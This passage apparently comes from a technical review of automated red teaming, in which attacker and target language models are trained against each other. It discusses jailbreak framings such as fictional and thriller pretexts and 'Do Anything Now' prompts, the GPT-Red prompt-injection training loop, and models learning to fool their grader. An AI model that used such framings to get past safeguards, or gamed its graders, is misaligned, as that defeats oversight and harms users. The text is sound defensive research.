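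The KL penalty is the closest common equivalent to a gradient penalty, because it also pulls a model towards a fixed point. But that point is the reference model, which needn't be an equilibrium strategy. Suppose a penalty in the *xy* game pulls the attacker towards *y* = 1, a preference for stories. The only resting point is then *y* = 0 and *x* = −γ. There the attacker mixes stories and riddles evenly, but the target is weaker against riddles than against stories, and a stronger penalty widens that gap.

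### How often each side updates

Little evidence supports any particular update schedule for language models. AdvGame updates both models at every step, while *Learning to Attack and Defend* alternates between them every ten steps. Its ablations test three parts of the method, with three training runs for each. The table gives attack success rates as means and standard deviations.

| Variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" prompts |
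|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Switching sides every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| No attacker pretraining | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| Rewards combined before normalising | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |

The last row concerns models with several rewards, such as one for a successful attack and one for a well-written prompt. The full method normalises each reward separately before adding them, so that a reward with little variation isn't outweighed by the others.

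The full method has the lowest average on all three tests, but most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Switching every ten steps instead of every step made almost no difference on WildJailbreak. The evidence for pretraining the attacker is somewhat stronger, partly because results on WildJailbreak varied much more without it.

The paper calls all the variants stable because their targets stayed helpful on harmless requests throughout training. Their helpfulness rules out a collapse into constant refusal but not cycling, because a target could stay helpful while its weaknesses moved from one kind of attack to another.

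### Averaged weights and older data

AdvGame's main method keeps a running average of each model's weights and uses the averaged models to write the attacks and answers for training. The data are therefore off-policy, meaning that they come from a different version of the model than the one that learns from them. The paper gives a decay rate of 0.95. This usually means that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each update and takes 5% from the latest weights, so it lags about 20 updates behind. (The formula in the paper has these shares the other way round, which would give almost no averaging.)

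In the ablation described earlier, the target was less safe and the reward curves were lower when the latest weights generated the data instead. The paper suggests that a model trained on its own latest output may overfit to recent changes.

The benefit in AdvGame probably comes from something the *xy* game leaves out. Averaging may smooth out noise, for example, or keep the data closer to the reference model. In the *xy* game, averaging helped because it combined past positions without affecting the players' moves, whereas AdvGame's averages generate the data for the next update. If each player in the *xy* game instead responds to a running average of the other with the same lag, the squared distance eventually grows by about 6% per step instead of 1%, because each player reacts to where its opponent used to be.

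Whether averaged weights help also depends on the learning algorithm. In the AdvGame variant that normalises scores within a group, the latest weights produced a safer target than averaged weights did. The paper suggests that this algorithm needs data that reflect the model's current behaviour. Averaged weights are therefore worth testing in a new setup, but they aren't a reliable default.

AdvGame also uses an idea from optimistic methods by judging each attack by the better of the target's two answers. Since training makes that answer more likely, the attacker in effect plays against a slightly improved target. This takes much less compute than simulating an update, but in the ablation it improved the final target only slightly.

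### Preventing disengagement

No update rule helps if one side always wins. Metz and colleagues note that when one network in a GAN, usually the discriminator, becomes much stronger, the other's learning signal becomes useless. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports the same imbalance in red teaming. When both models start without special training, the target soon dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding good ones.

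The paper's remedy is to train the attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1 before joint training begins. This raised a 7-billion-parameter attacker's success rate on one set of harmful requests from 15.8% to 72.5%. Removing a model's safety training was much less effective, as an abliterated Llama model succeeded on only 14.1% of the same requests.

A stronger attacker also seems to produce a more robust target. The target complied with 31.7% of disguised requests after training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, but only 21.2% after training with a 14-billion-parameter one. Its compliance with harmless requests that looked suspicious also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

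With a yes-or-no judge, the attack success rate gives early warning of disengagement. If the algorithm compares eight independent attempts at a time, fewer than 1% of groups have eight identical results when attacks succeed half the time. That share rises to 43% at a success rate of 10%, and to 92% at 1%. These tied groups contribute nothing to the update, so it is useful to plot their share alongside the rewards.

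Graded rewards can break some of these ties. *Learning to Attack and Defend* scores an answer on how well it matches the harmful request, how harmful it is and how detailed it is, so a partial success earns more than a complete failure. The attacker earns a separate reward for writing a coherent prompt that follows its instructions. This reward keeps the attacker learning when every attack fails, but it doesn't measure how close each attack came to working.

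AdvGame's comparisons avoid ties because the judge has to pick a winner whenever both attacks are faithful to the request. But if two attacks fail equally badly, the choice may be close to random and add mostly noise, so steady updates don't prove that the models are still learning from each other.

Developers can also adjust the training schedule. Shi and colleagues list mismatched rates of change as one cause of disengagement in coevolution, and alternating updates as one remedy. The scheme described earlier, in which the target trains only after at least four successful attacks, goes further by pausing the target until the attacker catches up. If the threshold is too high, the target may not train on the rare attacks that still work.

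The reward curves in *Learning to Attack and Defend* show a more balanced run. The pretrained attacker starts with high rewards and the target with low ones. The target then improves at the attacker's expense, and both curves fluctuate before levelling off after about 500 steps. The paper recommends keeping the target checkpoint from when the attack reward first levels off, since further training risks overfitting the target to a narrow set of attacks.

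A level curve doesn't prove that the models have reached equilibrium, though. The learning rate in these runs followed a cosine schedule, which usually falls close to zero by the end of training, so the curves may have levelled off partly because the updates had become tiny. To check, a developer could restart training from that point with a higher learning rate. If the rewards swing again, the smaller updates were hiding a cycle or some other instability.

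## Training against past and parallel opponents

The update rules described so far train each model only against its partner's current version. This can cause gradient cycles, and a model that beats the latest opponent may still lose to one from the start of the run. Developers therefore train each model against a wider range of opponents, using either saved earlier versions of its partner or several partners in parallel.

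### From the latest opponent to the whole history

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the problem. Suppose a developer trains a series of players, each a best response to the one before. If the first plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each new player has a 100% win rate against its predecessor, but the fourth player is identical to the first.

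Fictitious play, a method from 1951, makes each new player a best response to the whole history, with every earlier player counting equally. If the history contains *r* rocks, *p* papers and *s* scissors, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a new player's total score against it is *s* − *p* for rock, *r* − *s* for paper and *p* − *r* for scissors. Suppose the first player plays rock and later players break ties by switching to a new move. The history then develops like this:

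| Players so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best average score against the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.083 |
| 30 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 0.033 |
| 300 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 0.003 |

The moves still cycle in the same order, now in runs of three, but each move's share of the history approaches one third. If each share were exactly one third, no opponent could gain anything.

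But only the average becomes hard to beat. The 300th player always plays paper, so it loses every game to scissors. This matters for red teaming because a developer normally releases one target rather than an average of all the saved versions.

Releasing a random mixture wouldn't help much. Suppose the developer picks one of three saved targets at random for each conversation, and each target is vulnerable to a different kind of attack. Any one of these attacks succeeds a third of the time, but an attacker who repeats it in ten new conversations succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

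The developer needs a single target that resists every attacker in the training history. No such player exists in rock-paper-scissors. A language model is more likely to succeed because it can learn to resist attacks framed as riddles without becoming vulnerable to attacks framed as stories. Past attackers are then useful mainly for revealing which attacks the target has forgotten how to resist.

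### Cycles in backgammon

Pollack and Blair found similar cycles in backgammon, a much richer game. They took every 5,000th player from their run of 100,000 generations and pitted these players against each other in 1,000-game matches. The player from generation 45,000 beat the one from 70,000, which beat the one from 85,000, which beat the one from 45,000.

The run was still making progress overall, as win rates against three fixed benchmarks, the players from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, rose almost steadily. A run can therefore improve against fixed opponents and still produce players that lose to their own ancestors.

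Some of the cycles may be due to chance. Over 1,000 games, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, and if all the players were equally good, about a quarter of all trios would form a cycle by chance. The benchmark results show that the early players were weaker, but the later ones may have been close in strength.

Pollack and Blair weren't sure that cycling was bad. A small ring of champions might keep replacing each other and block further progress, but the same instability might stop a mediocre group from becoming entrenched. Their experiment doesn't show which effect was stronger.

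### Keeping an archive

The simplest remedy is to save a copy of each model at intervals and sometimes draw an opponent from the saved copies instead of using the current partner. This tests whether the attacker can still carry out its earlier attacks against old targets and whether the target can still resist old attackers.

Training the target on saved text from old attacks takes less compute than training it against saved attackers, because the old attackers don't have to be run. But the target can learn the surface features of replayed text, as it can with any fixed set of attacks. A saved attacker can write new attacks, and if it can query the target first, it can also adapt them. It seems sensible to use both, with saved text to check for forgetting and saved attackers for practice.

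Archives also fill up with opponents too weak for the current model to learn from, so sampling uniformly from the archive, as fictitious play does, wastes more and more compute as the run goes on.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

The double oracle algorithm uses the archive more selectively. It finds an equilibrium among the saved strategies, computes each side's best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, adds these responses and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both sides start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. Paper is now the equilibrium, because it beats rock and draws with itself. The best response to paper is scissors, so both add that too. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No response improves on it, so the algorithm stops.

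The algorithm reached the answer after two rounds of additions, whereas fictitious play keeps getting closer without quite settling. But the algorithm had to add every move in the game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) cites rock-paper-scissors as an example of this worst case. Nobody could list every possible prompt, so the approach is useful for language only if a manageable number of strategies covers most of what matters.

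Their own method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), replaces exact best responses with models trained by reinforcement learning. For an attacker and a target, it would work as follows:

1. Start with one attacker and one target.
2. Play every saved attacker against every saved target and record the average scores in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each saved model should appear as an opponent.
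4. Train a new attacker against targets drawn with those frequencies, and a new target against attackers drawn in the same way.
5. Save both and return to step 2.

Several older methods are special cases that differ only in step 3:

| How often each saved opponent appears | Method |
|---|---|
| Always the latest one | Iterated best response |
| All equally often | Fictitious play |
| At the equilibrium frequencies | Double oracle |

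Equilibrium frequencies can give some saved models no weight, so the new model never trains against them and may perform badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every saved model a minimum share of the games. In a small poker game, they got the lowest exploitability by splitting 40% of the games evenly among all the saved models.

The table in step 2 takes many exchanges to fill. With 20 attackers and 20 targets it has 400 entries, and adding one model to each side requires 41 more. At 1,000 exchanges per entry, that is 41,000 exchanges before the next round of training begins. A parallel version, which Lanctot and colleagues call deep cognitive hierarchies, avoids the table. It fixes the number of levels in advance, trains one model per player at each level against the models at the levels below, and estimates the frequencies during training.

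They tested this version on laser tag, in which two players move around a map and score points by tagging each other with a beam. They compared the combined score of players that had trained together with that of players from separate training runs. The table shows how much lower the combined score was when the players came from separate runs.

| Map | Ordinary joint training | Ten levels, full mixture | Ten levels, top level only |
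|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Small 3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Small 4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

The last column matters most for red teaming, since a developer would usually release only the latest target. On two of the maps, the top-level player alone kept only part of the benefit, but it still lost far less than a player from ordinary training.

The gains also levelled off quickly. On the third map, the full mixture lost 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. Laser tag isn't zero-sum, because being tagged costs no points, so these figures may not carry over to games with opposed rewards. In two other games that needed little coordination, ordinary training lost almost nothing.

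The poker results were more mixed. PSRO and its parallel version reduced exploitability faster at first, but a neural version of fictitious play ended up with lower exploitability. PSRO and its parallel version scored higher against fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these two methods had learned to take advantage of weak play, while fictitious play had learned a safer strategy. For a target model, the safer strategy is probably the better goal.

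### AlphaStar's league

The best-known use of such a population is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that it was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. It trained in a "league" with three kinds of player, whose opponents KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) summarises:

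| Player | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all past players | Become strong against everyone |
| Main exploiter | The main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | All past players | Find weaknesses that the whole league shares |

All three start from a model trained on human games, and each occasionally adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. An exploiter only has to find one strategy that the main agents can't handle, not become a good all-round player. Its frozen copy keeps that strategy in the league for the main agents to train against. When an exploiter adds a copy, the developers can reset the exploiter to the original human-trained model, and it can then look for a different weakness.

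In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, the researcher Oriol Vinyals said that AlphaStar had learned to plug a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit. He attributed this to reinforcement learning in general, but "especially" to the exploiters.

AlphaStar also addressed weak opponents in the archive by choosing past players more often if the learner still lost to them. If the weight is (1 − *w*)², for example, where *w* is the learner's win rate against that opponent, a player the learner beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

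Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in smaller runs on one map. Plain self-play produced a highly rated player, but its worst results against its own past versions showed that it was more prone to forgetting. Adding exploiters to the league made the main agents stronger. The self-play result is a warning for red teaming, because a good average score concealed the forgetting.

Later work tried to direct the exploiters' search. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a goal and reports that these exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which had no goals. The red-teaming equivalent would be to assign each attacker a kind of attack, such as impersonation or gradual persuasion, instead of hoping that attackers will specialise by themselves.

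### The Red Teaming Game

*Red Teaming Game* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied PSRO to language models. The attacker and target, both based on a three-billion-parameter model, held three-turn conversations, and a separate cost model judged how harmful the target's answers were. In each round of training, the algorithm computed an equilibrium mixture of saved models for each side, trained a new attacker and a new target against the other side's mixture, and added both to the population. The training also encouraged messages that varied in meaning.

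Exploitability, measured here as the sum of what the attacker and the target could each gain by switching to a best response, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds. Developers worry about the attacker's gain, but the sum doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.8 would go to the attacker.

It is also only an estimate, because finding the true best response would mean searching every possible way of writing attacks, and training a model only approximates it. If that model is weak, the target looks closer to equilibrium than it is. The fall is good evidence that the two populations were becoming harder for this training method to improve on, but weaker evidence that the target could withstand a stronger attacker. It also doesn't show whether training against only the latest opponent would have done as well.

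The population didn't guarantee variety either. Ma and colleagues found that the attacks became somewhat less semantically diverse during training, as the attackers went deeper into single topics, but varied more from one turn of the conversation to the next.

### How GPT-Red trains

Wallace and colleagues used several targets on a far larger scale to train GPT-Red. Most of its attacks are indirect prompt injections, the planted instructions that Yang and colleagues also studied. Each iteration of their training loop has seven steps:

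1. The algorithm chooses a task and one target from the population.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, for example in a search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining private data.
3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the target. It can see how the target responded, often with the probabilities of the words it produced, and revise the draft before submitting a final version. The algorithm discards the trial runs.
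4. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, which earn a reward of 0.
5. The algorithm inserts the final attack into the target's task and lets the target continue from there.
6. The attacker earns reward if it achieves its goal, and the target earns reward for completing the original task.
7. Both models update their weights.

Step 3 makes a varied population especially useful. An attacker that writes one message without seeing the target's reaction can't identify its target, so it does best with an attack that works on most targets. GPT-Red can probe the target first and then choose its attack.

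Wallace and colleagues found that in preliminary runs with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding many targets, especially ones highly robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged it to look for each target's weaknesses. They don't quantify the collapse, so it's hard to say how many targets are enough, but the explanation is plausible. If the only target has one serious weakness, the attacker is rewarded for exploiting it until training fixes it. With several targets, an attack that works on only one earns no reward in most exchanges unless the attacker can tell when to use it.

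Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against nine frozen targets, then tried the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer. They conclude that the attacker had learned to inspect its opponents and tailor its attacks to them.

An attacker that had memorised a separate trick for each of the nine targets could also produce this pattern, which would be co-adaptation with nine partners instead of one. To distinguish the two explanations, a developer has to test the attacker on a target it hasn't trained against, as part of the final tests. Because the targets were frozen, the experiment provides evidence about the attacker's variety but not about how a population affects a target that is still learning.

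The full run started from GPT-5.5 and used earlier OpenAI models and GPT-5.5 itself as targets. It took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red earned its rewards against other models, so it couldn't settle on a convention with GPT-5.6 while learning to attack, an advantage that Wallace and colleagues don't emphasise. GPT-5.6 could still have overfitted to GPT-Red's style, because training an attacker against many targets doesn't expose the final target to many attackers.

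### What a population costs

With a larger population, the developer has to store and run more models, and each model takes part in fewer exchanges if the total is fixed. For example, if 9,000 exchanges are split evenly among nine targets, each target appears in only 1,000. Each exchange doesn't necessarily take more compute, because an attacker still meets one target at a time.

Small adapters reduce the storage needed. La Malfa and colleagues' largest adapters added 1.8% to the size of the model, so 20 saved pairs would add about 36%, whereas 20 full copies would take 20 times the space. But adapters on the same frozen model may well share many of its weaknesses, which would make them less useful as separate opponents.

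*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow AlphaStar's design for StarCraft while consuming training data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed and generating it at 1/73. Its smaller league had one main agent and four exploiters, whereas AlphaStar's had three main agents, one for each of the game's races. Lanctot and colleagues gained little from going beyond five levels, so a developer with a small budget would probably benefit more from a few opponents with different roles than from a long archive.

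### Choosing opponents and avoiding near-copies

A model learns little from weak opponents, even if they behave unpredictably. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) studied a small game in which an attacker sends units against four defenders. When both sides learned together, the attacker approached from two sides at once in 94% of games, and the defenders spread out to cover several threats in 93%. Against opponents that moved at random, the figures were 14% and 13%.

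The comparison exaggerates the effect on the attacker. Its games against random defenders lasted only 14 steps on average, compared with 83 in joint training, so it had less time to try anything elaborate. The defenders rarely spread out even though their games against the random attacker lasted 216 steps, so short games don't explain their behavior.

Filling a population with near-copies of the same opponent can make training worse. Suppose an archive contains three players that always play rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. If training draws from them equally, 60% of the opponents play rock, and the best response is to play paper every time. The new player then loses to scissors, even though the archive included a scissors player.

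Equilibrium frequencies avoid this problem. They give paper and scissors one third each and split the remaining third among the three rock players, so adding copies of rock doesn't change how often each move is played. This is a good reason to compute a table of results even if full PSRO would take too much compute. If almost the same attacks succeed against two saved targets, the developer can treat them as one or drop the older one.

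The same test shows whether parallel opponents differ in ways that matter. If nine targets all fail against the same attacks, training against them is roughly equivalent to training against one, however differently they write. Versions of a model saved a few steps apart will often share weaknesses in this way, and models with the same starting point and training data may too. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi results suggest that models from other developers, or at least from separate training runs, are more likely to differ, although they may also share weaknesses if they learned from similar text.

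### Variety and reward-seeking

More varied training could also encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and aims for that instead of the intended task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, and reward-seeking is one such strategy.

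The run of 9,000 exchanges shows roughly why. With nine targets, a trick that works on only one can earn reward in at most 1,000 exchanges. Careful probing, which the developer wants, can earn reward in all 9,000. But so can a way of fooling the judge, if all nine targets share a judge.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion. In it, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. A reader's comment adds that reward-seeking must also transfer between environments more easily than the model can learn the skills specific to each one. Another comment points out that generality isn't bad in itself, since arithmetic is also useful in many environments.

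The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that one OpenAI model sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Both studies compare models at different stages of training rather than models trained on more and less varied tasks, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

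Applying the prediction to red teaming is an extrapolation, but the precaution is easy to take. A developer who adds targets can also rotate between several judges, so that fooling one of them doesn't earn reward in every exchange.

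## Keeping the attacker's attacks varied

Training against several targets encourages the attacker to vary its attacks. But the usual reward counts only successes, so an attacker that has found one kind of attack that works can keep repeating it, and the target gets little training against other kinds.

### Why a success-only reward narrows the attacks

The update formula is part of the cause. It gives each attack a weight of (r − m) / s. Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks for one request and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

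| Successes out of 16 | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

The formula does not measure how much the attacks differ from one another. Four near-copies of the same bedtime story get +1.73 each, the same as four unrelated attacks would. A lone success gets +3.87 because successes on that request were rare, whether or not the attack was unusual.

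Now suppose the 16 attacks are eight stories, three of which succeed, and eight riddles, one of which succeeds. The stories' weights add up to +2.3 and the riddles' to −2.3, so the update makes riddles rarer even though one of them worked. If two of each had succeeded, both sums would be zero. The attacks therefore become less varied when one kind succeeds more often than another, whether because it works better or by chance, and each update gives that kind more chances to succeed.

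A KL penalty for moving away from the original model helps keep the attacker's attacks varied, but often only weakly. For an attacker that maximises its success rate minus the penalty, the optimal odds of writing one attack rather than another are the original model's odds multiplied by exp(g/β), where g is the first attack's success rate minus the second's and β is the weight of the penalty. If the original model writes two attacks equally often and one succeeds ten percentage points more often, the optimal odds in favour of that attack are about 485 million to one with β at 0.005, and 2.7 to one with β at 0.1.

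However, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that a high β keeps the attacker close to a model that may be bad at red teaming. Raising β may also not be enough to keep attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker's attacks became less varied with β at 0.1, though that method also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which weakens the penalty relative to the rewards.

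### Early cases

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test cases for another, because the cost of writing them by hand limits their number and variety. One of their methods trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a classifier of offensive text supplying the reward. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), attackers trained this way overfit to the reward and repeat nearly the same successful attack.

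Beutel and colleagues measured this with their own version of the method. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the texts become less alike. Attacks by an untrained model were 0.24 apart on average, and 1% of them succeeded. After the model was trained on success alone, 96% of its attacks succeeded, but they were only 0.02 apart.

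Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, saw the same thing when they removed the reward term for variety. The attacker converged on a very narrow set of prompts, one of which was little more than "would you" repeated.

By June 2026, attackers wrote far better prose, but their attacks still lacked variety. When the attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, it almost always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The paper suggests that this narrowness may explain why its jointly trained target did relatively poorly against "Do Anything Now" prompts, which look nothing like a novelist's question.

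### Three runs that lost over a third of their variety

Two studies from November 2026 tracked the narrowing update by update. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* paired a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with a much smaller target, Phi-4-mini, and rewarded the attacker only for success. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests it hadn't trained on. The study measured variety as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, expressed as a percentage of the untrained attacker's average.

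After 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial diversity. In two of them, diversity first rose to 141% and 166% of its initial level, and none fell below 75% until at least the tenth update. Meanwhile, the attackers became much more effective. Their first attempts had succeeded against the original target on at most 4% of requests, and by the end they succeeded on 58% to 85%.

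The mix of successful attacks also changed. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of them in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests to put the content into another format, such as a summary or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%.

Some of the measured decline in variety occurred because the attacks grew longer in all three runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the three runs kept 71%, 68% and 72% of their variety, so length accounts for perhaps a fifth of the decline. The decision to stop after 12 rounds depended partly on the results so far, which makes the study's error margins somewhat too narrow.

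### What happens when the target stays frozen

Those runs had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether joint training had caused the narrowing. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, therefore ran the same setup with joint training, with a frozen target, and with joint training with the attacker's learning rate halved. All success rates below are against the original target.

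| | Joint training | Frozen target | Half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity kept after 12 updates | 89% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Diversity kept after 24 updates | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Attack success after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacks lost variety sooner against the frozen target, but joint training only delayed the loss. The small difference at the end of training means little, because the order reversed when the attackers wrote a fresh set of attacks after the last update, with 52% for joint training and 56% for the frozen target.

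The gap after 12 updates is probably smaller than it looks. The three earlier joint-training runs had kept between 70% and 76% at that stage, so 89% was unusually high. The first two updates in the frozen-target run also changed the attacker drastically, which may have made its attacks narrow sooner. Still, its 50% is well below all four joint-training results. Each version had only one run, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

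Halving the learning rate preserved more diversity, but mostly because the attacker learned less. At checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, the slower attacker kept an average of 71% of its diversity, compared with 87% under ordinary joint training and 64% against the frozen target. Each average covers only a few checkpoints, but slower learning did not appear to yield more variety at a given level of success.

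To find where the narrowing begins, Tava also compared the successful attacks on each request with all the attacks on that request. The successful ones were more alike from the first update onward. The small number of successes doesn't explain this, because a random selection of attacks would on average be as varied as the full set. New attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. This advantage was about the same in all three versions and didn't shrink noticeably after the target had trained.

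These results fit the story-and-riddle example, in which some attacks work better and the reward makes them more common. They don't prove that this happened, because Tava never changed the reward or measured how an update altered the probability of a given attack. All the runs also used one judge, with no human check, so an attacker could have been learning which answers that judge tends to call harmful rather than which attacks work on the target.

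### Why Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed varied

Liu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with Self-RedTeam. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by embedding similarity, than those of an attacker trained against a frozen target. They also counted "effective strategies" using the formula 2<sup>*H*</sup>, where *H* is the entropy in bits of the mix of tactics. Four equally common tactics give *H* = 2 and a count of 4. Self-RedTeam scored 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained against a frozen target.

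Run length could explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 training steps. If Tava had stopped joint training after eight attacker updates, diversity would have been at 110% of its initial level, and at least one attack would have succeeded on 92% of requests. But steps in the two setups aren't comparable, and Self-RedTeam's diversity showed no similar decline by the end of its training.

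The baselines also differ. The 17.8% compares two trained attackers, whereas Tava's figures compare each attacker with its untrained self. When Liu and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, using a Llama model without safety guardrails, the increase was about 4%, which is still very different from the loss of almost half that Tava found.

Differences in how variety was measured explain less of the gap between the two results. Tava's main figure compares attacks on the same request, while Liu and colleagues appear to compare attacks on many different requests. But Tava's jointly trained attacker also lost variety between requests, where the average distance fell by 41%.

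A more likely explanation is that Tava's target learned too little. Joint training discourages the attacker from repeating itself only if the target learns to resist the attacks that work. Tava's target trained for around 144 optimisation steps in total, about 12 per update, while the attacker trained for up to 1,536. At the end of joint training, 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against the current target, about the same as against the frozen one. Self-RedTeam's target, by contrast, ended up giving almost no harmful answers during training. Tava's joint training may therefore have been close to training against a frozen target, and Tava acknowledges that training the target more could change the result.

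Another difference is that Tava reused 96 requests throughout each run, while Liu and colleagues drew on 26,000 and used each prompt once. Self-RedTeam's attacker also had to disguise harmless requests, which calls for different tactics. Private reasoning seems to have mattered a great deal too. A jointly trained version of Self-RedTeam without it produced the least diverse attacks of the methods Liu and colleagues compared. This undercuts their claim that joint training, rather than any particular component, drives the diversity.

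### Measures that disagree

These studies also show that a single measure of variety can easily be misleading. In Tava's joint training run, 83% to 88% of the late attacks began with the same four words. Yet a measure of shared three-word sequences barely changed, because attacks on the same request had few such sequences in common to begin with.

Embedding distance also failed to show how much one kind of attack dominated. At the end of one of the three earlier runs, a single kind made up 79% of successes, while in another the largest kind made up only 32%. Yet the two runs had kept almost the same share of their initial embedding diversity, 64% and 62% respectively.

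| Measure | What it compares | How the attacker can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, such as Self-BLEU | Shared sequences of words | Use synonyms |
| Embedding distance | Overall meaning | Add unrelated text or change the topic |
| Strategy labels | Kind of attack | Add surface features of another kind |
| Perplexity | How surprising the text is to the original model | Repeat one strange attack |

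The attacker gains nothing by exploiting a measure that is only used to monitor training. Once the measure is part of the reward, the attacker can increase its reward by exploiting any weakness in the last column.

### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward attacks for being new. Hong and colleagues start from the usual reward with a KL penalty and add an entropy bonus and novelty rewards. The entropy bonus rewards the attacker for writing text to which it assigned low probability. The novelty rewards shrink the more an attack resembles earlier ones, so repeating an attack brings less reward each time, even if it still works.

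An attacker can easily increase its entropy bonus without varying its strategy, because wording can vary much more than strategy can. Choosing evenly among eight kinds of attack adds three bits of entropy, while writing the same thriller every time but choosing evenly between two synonyms in each of 20 places adds 20 bits.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* tested an entropy bonus that applied only to the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker usually commits to a strategy. The average embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as thrillers, but every attack still placed the harmful request in an innocent-looking fictional or professional setting. With a bonus 50% larger, the text became incoherent. A second method, which balances the updates to keep entropy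 steady, barely changed attack success or embedding distance.

Novelty rewards have worked somewhat better. Beutel and colleagues compared their own method with Hong and colleagues', training attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against a fixed GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Distance between attacks | Distance in style | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
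| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty reward from Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Varied goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The novelty reward quadrupled the measured distance between attacks, but the success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. Beutel and colleagues also found that the attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

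Results were similarly uneven in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). Reinforcement learning alone didn't increase diversity, and the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. Adding a diversity reward sometimes made attacks both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals, but in other runs training collapsed and left a very poor attacker.

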